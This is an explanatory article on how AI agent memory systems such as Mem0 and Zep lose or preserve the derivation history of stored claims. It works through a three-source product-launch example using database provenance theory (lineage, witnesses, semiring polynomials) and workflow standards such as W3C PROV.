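# Evaluating whether agent memory preserves the derivation history of stored claims

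## What is the derivation history of a stored claim, and how is it lost?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, reading messages and documents and calling tools such as a calendar or a database. The model works only from the text in its context window, which has a fixed size. An agent that deals with the same people for months therefore needs a store outside the model, called its long-term memory. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, but whose agent, lacking memory, suggests chicken for dinner in a later session.

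In many agent memory systems, a language model reads the conversation and writes down short statements, such as "The user is vegetarian", and the agent later reasons from those statements instead of the conversation itself. A source event is one dated item that the agent received or observed, such as a user's message, a document or the result of a tool call. A stored claim is a statement that the agent has written to long-term memory. Consolidation is the step that extracts, merges, summarises or rewrites material into stored claims. The derivation history of a claim, or its provenance, is the record of which source events it came from and how the agent combined them.

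Provenance loss occurs when a claim survives in memory but its derivation history is missing, wrong or unusable. Zep (2026), a company that sells memory infrastructure for agents, gives a medical example. An agent looks up a patient and retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy." The memory was built from an export of the hospital's records, a PDF lab report and something the patient typed into an intake chat. An allergy recorded by a clinician should carry different weight in a treatment decision from one the patient mentioned in passing, but the sentence reads the same in both cases. In the talk *Citation Needed*, Zep's founder Daniel Chalef adds that the presence of clinical documents in the input is not evidence that this fact came from them (Chalef, 2026).

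### From source events to stored claims

The 2025 version of Mem0, a widely cited memory system, shows the usual pipeline. The system builds a prompt from the newest pair of messages, typically a user's message and the assistant's reply, along with ten earlier messages and a running summary of the conversation. A language model extracts candidate facts from this prompt. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar stored memories by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The model then picks one of four operations. ADD creates a new memory, UPDATE adds to an existing one, DELETE removes one that the new information contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged. When a question arrives later, the system searches the store and places the best matches in the context of the model that answers.

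A claim's derivation history can be lost at several points in this process. A model writes the running summary, so a candidate fact may draw on a message from weeks ago that is not in the prompt. Even a short follow-up can depend on an earlier turn. In an example from Mem0's documentation, the extractor has no earlier message to show who "he" is, so it can only write "User's male pet turned 5". With the earlier message, the claim becomes more specific, but it then has two source events, only one of which triggered the write. UPDATE merges new text into old text. NOOP discards confirmations, so the store does not change when a second person says the same thing.

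In April 2026, Mem0 replaced the four-way choice with a single model call that only adds claims. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company made the change because overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions removed things that mattered later. A user who moves from New York to San Francisco now has two memories where the old algorithm might have kept one. This preserves old claims but does not, by itself, connect any claim to its sources.

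Consolidation can also happen more than once. Mem0's release notes describe user profiles, which are structured summaries that a model fills in from a user's stored memories. At least two model calls separate each profile entry from the original conversation.

### A launch date with three sources

A small example makes the losses easier to see. An agent helping with a product launch receives three source events:

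- e1: a vendor's email gives delivery on 3 March 2026.
- e2: Ana, the user, says that launch comes five working days after delivery.
- e3: Ben says separately that launch is on 10 March.

Memory stores only "Launch is on 10 March".

This statement is correct, and Ana's rule and Ben's date agree. Delivery is on Tuesday 3 March 2026, so the fifth working day after it, not counting the weekend of 7 and 8 March, is Tuesday 10 March.

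But the stored claim doesn't include its sources, so a later reader cannot tell whether it came from Ana, Ben or the vendor. It also doesn't show that part of it was inferred. Ben stated the launch date outright, but neither Ana nor the vendor gave one, so the agent had to infer it from e1 and e2. The claim's two lines of support are missing too. The email and Ana's rule support the claim only together, while Ben's statement is enough alone. Database theory has an exact notation for this structure of "both of these, or that one".

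Suppose the vendor withdraws the delivery date. An agent that has the derivation history can work out that Ana's calculation has lost a premise but Ben's statement still supports the launch date. It might ask Ben where he got the date. If Ben also withdraws his statement, nothing supports the claim, although Ana's rule is still valid. If the vendor instead moves delivery to 5 March, Ana's rule gives a launch date of 12 March, which conflicts with Ben's date. An agent that stored only the sentence has no reason to connect an email about delivery with a claim about launch.

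*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, proposes that every memory write include the source type, the time, the authoring agent, the supporting evidence, the operation that transformed it, the confidence level and the update history. It also proposes that memories distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions. One such label per claim would not be enough for the launch date, which is an inference by way of Ana and an extracted fact by way of Ben, so each line of support needs its own label.

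### What raw retrieval keeps

The most conservative design leaves the source events alone and searches them directly. *MGMem* (2026) is a recent case. It picks out the mentions in each episode of dialogue (people, places, objects, dates) and links two mentions with a weight equal to the number of episodes in which both occur:

$$w_{uv} = |\{e : u, v \in T_e\}|$$

where $T_e$ is the set of mentions in episode $e$. If each event in the launch example counts as an episode, "delivery" and "3 March" share a link through e1, "launch" and "delivery" through e2, and "launch" and "10 March" through e3, each with weight 1. A search that starts from "launch" can follow these links to all three original texts. The links record only that two things came up together, and the system never rewrites the dialogue.

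A memory that stores messages verbatim preserves the speaker and wording, but it has no derivation history because it stores no derived claims. The answering model must redo the arithmetic for every question, and the memory doesn't record which turns the model used. Mem0 has a similar setting that stores messages exactly as they arrive.

Advocates of this design and of extraction disagree about when to decide what matters. Joshi (2026) reports in *Eywa* that True Memory, another system that retrieves preserved events, is based on the argument that extracting facts on arrival is the wrong starting point. Joshi partly agrees, because if an extractor discards a detail before anyone knows the question, no later search of the extracted facts will recover it. However, short facts are quicker to search and take up less of the model's context.

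### What extracted facts and graphs keep

Mem0's 2025 algorithm could lose much of the derivation history in the launch example. After e1, the store holds "Vendor delivers on 3 March 2026". When Ana speaks, the model fetches that memory and chooses UPDATE. If it condenses as it writes, the memory becomes "Launch is on 10 March". Ben's message then yields the same candidate, so the model chooses NOOP and Ben's statement never reaches the store.

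The add-only version would more likely keep the delivery date and the five-day rule as separate memories, which is an improvement. Ben's confirmation could still be lost because the program skips a new memory whose text exactly duplicates an existing one, according to an outside reading of the open-source code, *Mem0* (2026). The extractor can link related memories, but the link does not record that one follows from the other.

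Mem0's hosted platform has a history lookup that returns, for each change to a memory, the conversation input that led to it, the old and new text, the type of change and the times. The response format for an ordinary search, as given in Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, includes the memory's text, a relevance score, metadata, categories and dates, but no source messages. An agent that reasons from search results will therefore not see the origin of a claim unless a developer adds the history lookup or puts the source into the metadata.

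The *Mem0* code review found operation histories in the open-source version, but concluded that a reviewer cannot reconstruct the exact source passage, prompt version or model response from the default records. According to a later entry in Mem0's release notes, searches return an attribution field, which helps identify who spoke. Knowing the speaker matters more now because Mem0 stores the agent's own statements "with equal weight" beside the user's.

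Zep builds the link to sources into the memory itself. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, a graph of facts with dates attached, which the open-source software Graphiti constructs. Zep keeps the incoming items, which it calls episodes, verbatim in the store. According to Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, models extract entities such as people and products, extract facts as relationships between them, and date the facts where the source allows. They then match the entities against those already in the graph, merge duplicate facts, invalidate facts that the new episode contradicts, and update the summaries of the affected entities.

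Each fact carries a list of episodes. According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, the list holds the episode that first yielded the fact and any later episodes that reaffirmed or invalidated it. When the system decides that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, it must give the merged entity the episodes of both, or some facts can no longer be traced to a source.

This is far more than a single pointer, but the list is flat. If the fact "Launch is on 10 March" carries e1, e2 and e3, the list doesn't show that e1 and e2 support it only as a pair. This matters because Zep deletes a fact only when no remaining episode supports it, and it treats every listed episode as sufficient alone. That works for the penicillin allergy, where deleting the intake chat still leaves the hospital record and lab report to support the fact. But if e3 and then e1 are deleted, the launch date survives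 because Ana's message (e2) is still listed, even though its rule about five working days doesn't imply a date without a delivery date.

The same difficulty affects trust. Zep lets an application count a fact as verified either when any of its episodes is verified or only when all are, and argues well that an allergy warning and a consent form need opposite rules. Neither rule works for the launch date, which has verified support if Ben's message is verified or if the email and Ana's message both are.

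Zep might not produce this list. It extracts facts from one episode at a time, so Ana's message might yield only the five-day rule, and the launch date might enter the graph with Ben. The fact would then correctly list only e3, and the other line of support would exist only as two unconnected facts.

Eywa takes a stricter approach, which Joshi sums up as "evidence before belief". The system first stores each user turn unchanged, with its speaker role, time and session. Ordinary code then detects dates, names, amounts and similar values. A language model proposes facts, and a validator checks that each proposal's wording overlaps enough with the source, that its exact values match the detected ones, that its subject appears in the source or among known entities, and that it preserves negation and uncertainty. In one audit the validator rejected 11 of 132 proposals, mostly for too little overlap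 or invented values. Each accepted fact keeps a link to its evidence.

In the launch example, the text "10 March" appears in neither the email nor Ana's message. The check on exact values would therefore apparently treat a launch date computed from those two as invented, unless Ben's message was in the same stretch of evidence. Eywa would then store the delivery date, the rule and Ben's date as separate facts and leave the arithmetic to the answering model. That choice is defensible because it stops an inferred date from passing as a reported one, but it also means that the memory has no record of the harder case, a date derived from two sources together. Joshi allows a belief to rest on several pieces of evidence, but the links described there also don't mark which pieces support the belief only in combination.

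A lighter approach is to have the model state its grounds as it writes each memory. Mozilla's prompt for memories in the Firefox browser requires a short rationale for each memory and a verbatim piece of evidence, such as a page title, a search or a quotation from a chat. Session identifiers are optional. The stated rationale may not match what actually led the model to write the memory.

### What files keep

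Some agents keep their memory in plain text files and edit them directly. In the launch example, the agent might change a line in a project file from "Launch: five working days after delivery" to "Launch: 10 March". Asked about this design, Chalef said that once an agent has changed a file, it is hard to understand why it made the change and which sources justified it, and that the problem grows with the number of agents, users and sources. Chalef's company sells a rival design, but Chalef also acknowledged that such files work well on a desktop.

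Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to files, can recover the earlier line and show when it was edited and under whose name, but it records the reason only if the agent writes one. The project behind the *Mem0* code review keeps its own notes in Git and adds source citations and validation reports to them. A citation to e1 and e2 beside the launch date would let a reader reconstruct Ana's calculation. The edit history alone would show only that a rule was replaced by a date, and when, so the reader would have to guess at the email.

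### False, forgotten, and true without a history

Provenance loss is easy to confuse with two more familiar failures, storing a false claim, such as "Launch is on 17 March", and forgetting the claim entirely. Asking for the launch date can reveal either of these. If the memory holds the correct date but has lost its history, the agent answers that question correctly and fails a later one that depends on the history.

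| What memory holds | "When is the launch?" | "The vendor has withdrawn the delivery date. Does the launch date stand?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Launch is on 17 March" | Wrong date | No sound basis for an answer |
| No claim about the launch | No answer | No answer |
| "Launch is on 10 March", no history | Correct date | A guess |
| "Launch is on 10 March", with its history | Correct date | Yes, on Ben's word alone |

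Joshi sorts memory failures by where they arise. A belief that its source does not support is a grounding gap, and information that was never stored is a coverage gap. Joshi set out to diagnose wrong answers, so the list understandably has no entry for a correct answer based on a claim that has lost its history. In the launch example, the loss would become visible only after the vendor's withdrawal, possibly weeks after it occurred. It would appear as what Joshi calls a revision gap, in which the agent fails to apply a correction.

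A stored claim can also be false even when its provenance is recorded correctly. If Ben misread the calendar, a memory could record his statement faithfully and link it to the right message, but still hold a false date. Joshi states that provenance establishes that a source supports a claim, and that other checks are needed to establish whether the claim is true. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish support from influence, because a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A log showing that the agent read "Launch is on 10 March" before booking a venue would therefore explain the booking, but not show whether anyone had good grounds for the date.

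## What do databases mean by the provenance of a result?

A database query reads rows from stored tables and returns new rows. Since about 2000, database researchers have proposed several exact definitions of where a returned row came from, which differ in how much of the derivation they keep. These definitions are useful for agent memory because a stored claim, like a returned row, depends on other records, and a later reader may see it without them.

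The launch example can easily be written as a query over three tables, each with one row. The first table holds delivery dates, and its row is the vendor's (e1). The second holds rules for setting a launch date, and its row is Ana's (e2). The third holds launch dates that people have stated, and its row is Ben's (e3). The query joins deliveries to rules, pairing each delivery with the rules that apply to it, and works out a date from each pair. It then takes the union of these dates with the stated ones and merges duplicates, which leaves one row, 10 March. The calendar of working days is part of the query, so it doesn't appear in the history.

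### Lineage

Cui, Widom and Wiener gave one of the first formal definitions, for data warehouses. They defined the lineage of an output row as the set of all input rows that contributed to it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) sets out what "contributed" means for a single operation such as a join. The lineage is the largest set of input rows that meets two conditions: running the operation on that set alone returns the output row and nothing else, and each row in the set produces some result in combination with the others. For a longer query, one works backwards one operation at a time and collects the rows.

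The lineage of the launch date is therefore {e1, e2, e3}. This set is complete but flat, like the list of episodes that Zep attaches to a fact. Cheney and colleagues show the same weakness with a travel database. An agency called BayTours appears in the answer to "Which agencies offer boat tours?" because its own row joins with either of two boat tours. The lineage contains the agency's row and both tours, but it doesn't show that one tour would have been enough.

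### Where-provenance

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance that lineage combines. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the existence of a result. Where-provenance is the location from which the query extracted the data, such as one field of one row.

The where-provenance of "10 March" is the date field of Ben's message. The email and Ana's rule supply no location, because the query computed the date from them rather than copying it. Where-provenance therefore suits quotations. Mozilla's request for a verbatim piece of evidence and Eywa's check on exact values are both aimed at something close to it.

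Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. In the travel database, a query can take an agency's name from the table of agencies or from the table of tours. The two versions always return the same rows, but the name has a different where-provenance in each.

### Why-provenance and witnesses

Cheney and colleagues call a set of input rows a witness if it is enough, by itself, to make the query return the result. For the launch date, five of the eight subsets of {e1, e2, e3} are witnesses: {e3}, {e1, e2}, and the three other sets that contain one of these. Listing every witness is rarely practical because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the database, and most include rows that make no difference. The useful witnesses are minimal, meaning that removing any row would leave the set insufficient. The launch date has two minimal witnesses, {e1, e2} and {e3}. From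 here on, "witness" means a minimal one.

Why-provenance is a collection of sufficient sets, one for each way of deriving the result, that a program can compute from the structure of the query. A roundabout query can add unnecessarily large sets, but Cheney and colleagues prove that the minimal sets in the collection are exactly the witnesses, and that equivalent queries always have the same witnesses. This helps in testing memory because two agents whose procedures are equivalent should agree on the witnesses for a launch date, even if their logs look different.

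Witnesses also determine which results a deletion removes. A result disappears only when every witness has lost at least one row, so removing the launch date means deleting e3 and either e1 or e2. With a list of witnesses, it is easy to check whether a given deletion removes a result, but harder to choose what to delete. For queries that combine joins with unions, finding the smallest set of deletions that removes a chosen result is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any deletion can remove it without removing other results. An agent that has to forget a claim may face the same problem. Deleting Ana's rule would remove the calculated launch date, but it could also remove the dates of other products that follow the rule.

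### Provenance as a polynomial

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) starts from a similarity between four kinds of database: those with missing information, with probabilities, with duplicate rows and with lineage. Each kind labels its rows and has its own rules for combining the labels, but all four use one operation when rows are joined and another when identical rows are merged.

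Green and colleagues write the combination under a join as multiplication, which stands for joint use. They write the combination under a merge as addition, which stands for alternative derivations. A row that is absent has the label 0. The labels must form a commutative semiring, a set $K$ with two operations in which:

- addition and multiplication are each associative and commutative, with 0 and 1 as their respective identities;
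- multiplication distributes over addition, so $a(b + c) = ab + ac$;
- anything multiplied by 0 is 0.

Green and colleagues prove that the standard laws for rearranging joins, unions and selections hold for labelled tables if and only if the labels form a commutative semiring. In a commutative semiring, addition and multiplication follow the rules of school arithmetic, but there need not be subtraction.

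To obtain a row's how-provenance, label each input row with its own name and carry out the calculation symbolically. The launch date then has the polynomial

$$e_1 \cdot e_2 + e_3$$

The vendor's email and Ana's rule work together, and Ben's statement works alone. Withdrawing a source means setting its symbol to zero. If the vendor withdraws the delivery date,

$$0 \cdot e_2 + e_3 = e_3$$

and the claim survives on Ben's word. If Ben then withdraws too, the polynomial is 0 and the claim falls.

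Now suppose that Ben had no knowledge of his own. The agent had already worked out the date from e1 and e2 and posted it to the team, and Ben repeated what he read there. The line of support that runs through Ben needs all three sources, so the polynomial becomes

$$e_1 \cdot e_2 + e_1 \cdot e_2 \cdot e_3$$

Setting $e_1$ to zero removes both terms and leaves the claim unsupported, so the second term is not a separate reason to believe the date. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) describes semirings that obey the absorption law $a + ab = a$. Under that law, this polynomial simplifies to $e_1 \cdot e_2$, which no longer includes Ben's message.

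In another case, an agent writes down a launch date only when its own calculation and a colleague's statement agree. Both are then necessary, so the polynomial is $e_1 \cdot e_2 \cdot e_3$.

| Ben's role | Polynomial | Lineage | Vendor withdraws e1 | Ben withdraws e3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the date independently | e1·e2 + e3 | {e1, e2, e3} | Survives | Survives |
| Repeats the agent's inference | e1·e2 + e1·e2·e3 | {e1, e2, e3} | Falls | Survives |
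| Must confirm the calculation | e1·e2·e3 | {e1, e2, e3} | Falls | Falls |

The lineage is the same in every row, so no rule based only on a list of sources can get every outcome right. Zep's rule, which keeps a fact while any listed episode remains, would keep the claim in all six cases and be wrong in three. A rule that drops a claim as soon as any source is removed would also be wrong in three.

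Green and colleagues make the same point with two output rows that both depend on the inputs $r$ and $s$. Their polynomials are $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$, where $2r^2$ means two derivations that each use $r$ twice. Without $r$, the first row disappears and the second remains. This mattered for the system they had in mind. In a 2007 talk, Green and colleagues explained that their interest came from data sharing between independent databases, where each participant needs to decide which data to trust and to pass deletions on to the others. (Their paper uses "why-provenance" for what later authors call lineage, which can confuse anyone who reads the two literatures together.)

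The algebra cannot determine whether Ben's message is a new source or a repetition of what the agent said. If Ben was repeating the agent but the memory records the message as a new source, the memory will hold $e_1 \cdot e_2 + e_3$, and every later calculation will apply the algebra correctly to the wrong polynomial.

### One polynomial, several questions

The symbols in a polynomial can stand for more than presence or absence. Green and colleagues prove that evaluating a query with labels from any commutative semiring gives the same answer as computing the polynomial first and then substituting those labels. A memory system can therefore store one polynomial per claim and later evaluate it in whichever semiring suits the question. The table below evaluates the launch date's polynomial in semirings that Grädel and Tannen describe, using invented values.

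| Question | "+" becomes | "·" becomes | Values for e1, e2, e3 | Ben independent: e1·e2 + e3 | Ben repeating: e1·e2 + e1·e2·e3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim stand without the email? | or | and | false, true, true | true | false |
| How many derivations are there, if sources occur more than once? | plus | times | 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 30 |
| How much confidence does the best derivation deserve? | maximum | times | 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
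| How many minutes does the quickest re-check take? | minimum | plus | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | lower level | higher level | confidential, public, public | public | confidential |

*Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) gives the figure of 10 as an example for a result with provenance $x \times y + z$, the same form as the launch date's provenance. The last row can help determine whether the agent may share the date. If Ben announced the date from his own knowledge, the agent may share it freely, but if he was repeating a conclusion drawn from a confidential email, the date is still confidential.

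The number of derivations, shown in the counting row, is a poor measure of corroboration. When Ben merely repeats the agent, the number rises from 10 to 30, although the claim has lost its only independent support. Confidence, cost and clearance are not inflated this way because their semirings obey the absorption law.

Calculating a result's probability takes an additional step, correcting for overlap between alternative derivations. Cheney and colleagues describe Trio, a research database for uncertain data, in which one result has the formula $(t_1 \wedge t_4) \vee (t_1 \wedge t_5)$. If the rows are present with independent probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, adding the two products gives 0.77, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both alternatives hold. The correct probability is $0.7 \times (0.6 + 0.5 - 0.3) = 0.56$. With the confidence values in the table read as independent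 probabilities, the launch date has at least one sound line of support with probability 0.986 if Ben is independent, and 0.72 if he is not.

A memory does not always need to keep the whole polynomial. Deutch and Gilad (2016), in *Query By Provenance*, use the example of a trip from Argentina to Brazil with two possible itineraries, whose polynomial is $f \cdot e \cdot c \cdot a + a^2 \cdot c \cdot b$. The exponent shows that one itinerary crosses the same border twice. Why-provenance drops exponents and coefficients, so it loses this detail, and neither form records the order of the crossings. The witnesses are enough to decide whether a claim survives a withdrawal, because exponents, coefficients and absorbed terms never affect whether a polynomial becomes zero. A system that only has to handle withdrawals could store {{e1, e2}, {e3}} instead of the polynomial.

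### When a source changes

A withdrawn source is easier to handle than a corrected one. If the vendor moves delivery to 5 March, the polynomial $e_1 \cdot e_2$ shows that the calculated launch date depends on the email, but the new date can't be calculated from it because it doesn't include the query's step of counting five working days.

*Provenance Traces* (Cheney, Acar and Ahmed, 2008) studies a much fuller record, called a trace. A trace labels every value and lists each step of the computation, with the operation applied and the labels of the values it read. The paper identifies two guarantees that would qualify a trace as an explanation.

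Consistency means that the trace describes what happened. If it records that one value is the sum of two others, the values from that run must add up. Fidelity means that the trace can also be used to predict what would happen if the inputs changed. Adjusting the trace to the new inputs must give the same result, and the same new trace, as rerunning the query on those inputs.

Their example is a small program that returns $x + z$ if $y$ is true, and otherwise returns $z$. With $x = 42$, $z = 5$ and $y$ true, the result is 47. Consider three traces of this run:

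- "The result is 47" is consistent, but it gives 47 whatever the inputs are.
- "The result is $x + z$" is consistent and copes with a new $x$. If $x$ becomes 37, it correctly gives 42. But if $y$ becomes false, it still adds $x$, when the program would return 5.
- A trace that records the test on $y$, the branch taken and the expressions on both branches gives the right answer in every case.

An agent's memory can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent uses a stated launch date whenever someone has given one, and calculates the date only if nobody has. Once Ben has written e3, the record "copied from e3" is consistent. But if Ben withdraws it, the record implies that there is no launch date, whereas the agent would go back to e1 and e2 and calculate 10 March again.

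Cheney and colleagues first prove a partial form of fidelity: whenever the trace can adjust to new inputs, the result matches that of rerunning the query on those inputs. The adjustment is guaranteed to succeed only if, roughly, numbers replace numbers and tables replace tables. The proofs also require the query to have a fixed meaning, which a language model's rewriting step lacks.

Traces are large and hard to read, and Cheney and colleagues do not recommend them for everyday databases. They present traces as "the most detailed form of provenance we could imagine recording", a baseline for measuring what a smaller record leaves out. One can extract both where-provenance and semiring polynomials from a trace, even though where-provenance does not fit the semiring model. One can also extract an approximation to dependency provenance, which links each input to every part of the output that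 might change with it. No algorithm can compute the smallest correct set of these links in general.

According to the survey by Cheney and colleagues, some systems store provenance as they compute each result, which takes time and space. Others reconstruct it on request from the source data and the query, which adds no overhead to ordinary operation but is impossible once the source data is gone. A memory that discards conversations after extracting claims therefore has to record each claim's history at extraction, because it can't reconstruct that history later.

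### Claims that depend on an absence

In the queries so far, a new source can add a derivation but never remove one. Many claims in an agent's memory, however, depend on the absence of a message. "Launch is on 10 March unless the legal team objects" depends on there being no objection, and a claim about someone's current address holds only until a later message replaces it.

Database systems differ in the provenance they record for a result that depends on the absence of other data. Suppose a query returns every proposed launch date except those in a table of blocked dates. Under the definition of Cui, Widom and Wiener, the lineage of a returned date includes the whole table of blocked dates, most of which concern other launches. Trio keeps only the history of the proposed date, so its record doesn't link the returned date to a block that might be added later.

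One remedy is to add a form of subtraction, called monus, to the semiring. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) defines $x \ominus y$ as the smallest amount which, added to $y$, gives at least $x$. For whole numbers, this is ordinary subtraction that stops at zero. For why-provenance, it removes one collection of sets from another.

Neither version captures "unless". Let e4 be an objection from the legal team. With counting, the launch date has two derivations and the objection removes one, so the date survives. With why-provenance, removing {{e4}} from {{e1, e2}, {e3}} changes nothing, because {e4} was not in the collection. A Boolean formula does give the intended result:

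$$((e_1 \wedge e_2) \vee e_3) \wedge \neg e_4$$

A deeper obstacle, according to Grädel and Tannen, is that the provenance of "not $\varphi$" does not follow from the provenance of $\varphi$. When no objection exists, "the legal team objected" has the value 0, which does not show what makes the opposite true. They solve this by rewriting each formula so that negation applies only to basic facts. Each basic fact then gets two symbols, one for its presence and one for its absence, whose product is always 0. If $\bar{e}_4$ stands for the absence of an objection, the launch date has the provenance $(e_1 \cdot e_2 + e_3) \cdot \bar{e}_4$, which becomes 0 if an objection sets $\bar{e}_4$ to 0. For an agent, the second symbol could correspond to a dated entry recording that it checked the legal team's messages and found no objection.

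### Claims that count

The claim "Three people have confirmed the date" summarises a group of sources, an operation known in databases as aggregation. If one person withdrew, the count should drop to two, but Trio treats every row in the group as jointly necessary, so the whole claim would no longer hold. Later work keeps the total as a symbolic expression that links each contribution to its source, so that the total can be recalculated. Because this expression is not an ordinary number, a query cannot directly test whether it is at least two.

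Sen and colleagues address such tests, which the database language SQL expresses with a HAVING clause. Their method considers the combinations of sources that might be present and builds a label from those in which the condition holds. If c1, c2 and c3 are the three confirmations, the claim "at least two people have confirmed" ought to have the provenance

$$c_1 c_2 + c_1 c_3 + c_2 c_3$$

After one person withdraws, one pair remains and the claim still holds. Sen and colleagues prove that, for conditions on a count, their method agrees with this kind of expansion when the semiring obeys the absorption law and multiplication distributes over monus. Six of the twelve semirings they compare, including Boolean formulas and confidence scores, have both properties, but provenance polynomials and why-provenance do not.

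In general, the method has to enumerate the combinations, and each extra source doubles their number. Sen and colleagues give faster algorithms for some counts, sums, minimums and maximums. They have also implemented the method in ProvSQL, a system that adds provenance to an ordinary database, and it ran at a workable speed on a real dataset.

They also checked the algebra in the proof assistant Lean, which exposed errors in earlier papers. One paper stated that multiplication distributes over monus in why-provenance, so that $a \otimes (b \ominus c)$ always equals $(a \otimes b) \ominus (a \otimes c)$. This fails when $a$ is {{e1}}, $b$ is {{e2}} and $c$ is {{e1, e2}}, because the left side is {{e1, e2}} and the right side is empty. A program that relied on this law to simplify a claim's history could therefore turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

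## What do scientific workflow systems record?

A scientific workflow is a series of steps that each take data as input and produce other data as output. One step might align a brain scan with a reference image, and a later one might average several scans. Scientists build and run workflows in systems such as Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails. The steps are often separate programs by different authors.

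A workflow system usually treats each step as a black box. It records which data the step used and produced, and has to treat every output as depending on every input. A database, by contrast, can compute a polynomial for each result because it can inspect the query and distinguish joins from unions. An agent's memory is closer to a workflow than to a database, because the language model that turns messages into claims is also a black box.

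A workflow's design lists the possible steps and how they connect, while the record of a run lists the data, settings and steps used in that run. For example, the design of Mem0's 2025 algorithm allows four operations, but only the record of a run could show that the model chose UPDATE for Ana's message about the launch.

### One workflow and nine queries

By 2006, many research groups had built provenance systems that were hard to compare. *The First Provenance Challenge* (Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues, 2008) reports an exercise in which every team worked on the same workflow and nine queries. The organisers meant it to be informative rather than competitive.

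The workflow makes an average brain image from four scans, in 15 steps:

1. Four runs of a program called align_warp compare each scan with a reference image and work out how to adjust it.
2. Four runs of reslice make the adjustments.
3. One run of softmean averages the four adjusted scans.
4. Three runs of slicer cut the average along the x, y and z axes.
5. Three runs of convert turn the slices into graphics.

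Teams didn't have to process any images. The organisers supplied the intermediate files, so a team could use dummy programs that accepted the right input and returned the right output.

The first query retrieves everything that led to the x-axis graphic. The answer, which can be worked out from the list of steps on the Provenance Challenge website, consists of 11 of the 15 steps and ten input files (four scans, the reference image and a header file for each). The other two slices and their conversions play no part. The second leaves out everything before the averaging. Another finds alignments that used a particular setting and ran on a Monday. The seventh finds the differences between two runs, the second made after a user replaced the final conversion with two other steps.

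Sixteen teams took part, and most could handle all nine queries, but Moreau and colleagues could not tell whether the teams' answers were equivalent. They noted that participants had found some queries ambiguous and that the field had no consistent terminology. The myGrid team, for example, explained on its Provenance Challenge page that it had limited the first query to a single run to avoid returning too many results. The systems also recorded different things. Some described how one file derived from another, while others logged events, such as one program writing a file and another then opening it.

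The queries also showed that keeping a record does not make it usable. The developers of PASS, which collects provenance on ordinary Unix computers, admit in *PASSing the provenance challenge* that their query model had been "make the data available via Berkeley DB", a database library. The challenge forced them to write a query tool.

This is a useful precedent for testing agent memory because it gave very different systems the same scenario and questions. Its main weakness was that it compared which queries each team could answer but didn't score the answers against a key. For the first query, a key of 11 steps and ten files would have let the organisers count missing and unnecessary items.

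### A common vocabulary

The series of challenges led to the Open Provenance Model, a shared format for exchanging records between systems. *The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)* (Moreau, Clifford and colleagues, 2011) defines the model and the inferences that a program may draw from a record. The model represents a history as a graph of artifacts (such as files), processes and agents. The *Open Provenance Model (OPM) OWL Specification* lists five kinds of link: "used", "was generated by", "was derived from", "was controlled by" and "was triggered by".

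In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a successor called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines PROV's three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or software. Ana, Ben and the vendor are therefore all agents in PROV.

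Five relations matter most for a stored claim:

| Relation | Meaning | Launch example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The calculation uses the vendor's email |
| Generation | An activity finishes producing a new entity | The calculation produces "10 March" |
| Derivation | An entity results from transforming, updating or building on another | The calculated date derives from the email and Ana's rule |
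| Attribution | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | Ben is responsible for his message |
| Invalidation | An entity ceases to exist or expires | The vendor withdraws the delivery date |

In PROV, an entity has fixed aspects, so each new version of a memory's text is a new entity. A PROV record can link the new version to the old one as a revision and mark a copied passage as a quotation. It can also include the workflow's design, called a plan, so that a reader can compare the intended steps with those that ran.

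An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a model may read a message that has no effect on the claim it writes. PROV does not specify how to determine whether a derivation occurred, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

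### The launch date as a PROV graph

The history of the launch date could look like this in PROV's text notation, where c1 is the date the agent calculated, c2 is the date it took from Ben's message, and "launch" is the stored claim.

```
entity(e1)  entity(e2)  entity(e3)
entity(c1)  entity(c2)  entity(launch)

wasAttributedTo(e1, vendor)
wasAttributedTo(e2, ana)
wasAttributedTo(e3, ben)

used(calculate, e1)
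used(calculate, e2)
wasGeneratedBy(c1, calculate)
wasDerivedFrom(c1, e1)
wasDerivedFrom(c1, e2)

used(extract, e3)
wasGeneratedBy(c2, extract)
wasDerivedFrom(c2, e3)

used(merge, c1)
used(merge, c2)
wasGeneratedBy(launch, merge)
wasDerivedFrom(launch, c1)
wasDerivedFrom(launch, c2)
```

PROV requires that if two activities generate the same entity, they do so at the same moment. If the agent calculated the date before Ben wrote, "calculate" and "extract" therefore cannot both produce the launch claim directly, and the graph needs two separate dates and a step that merges them.

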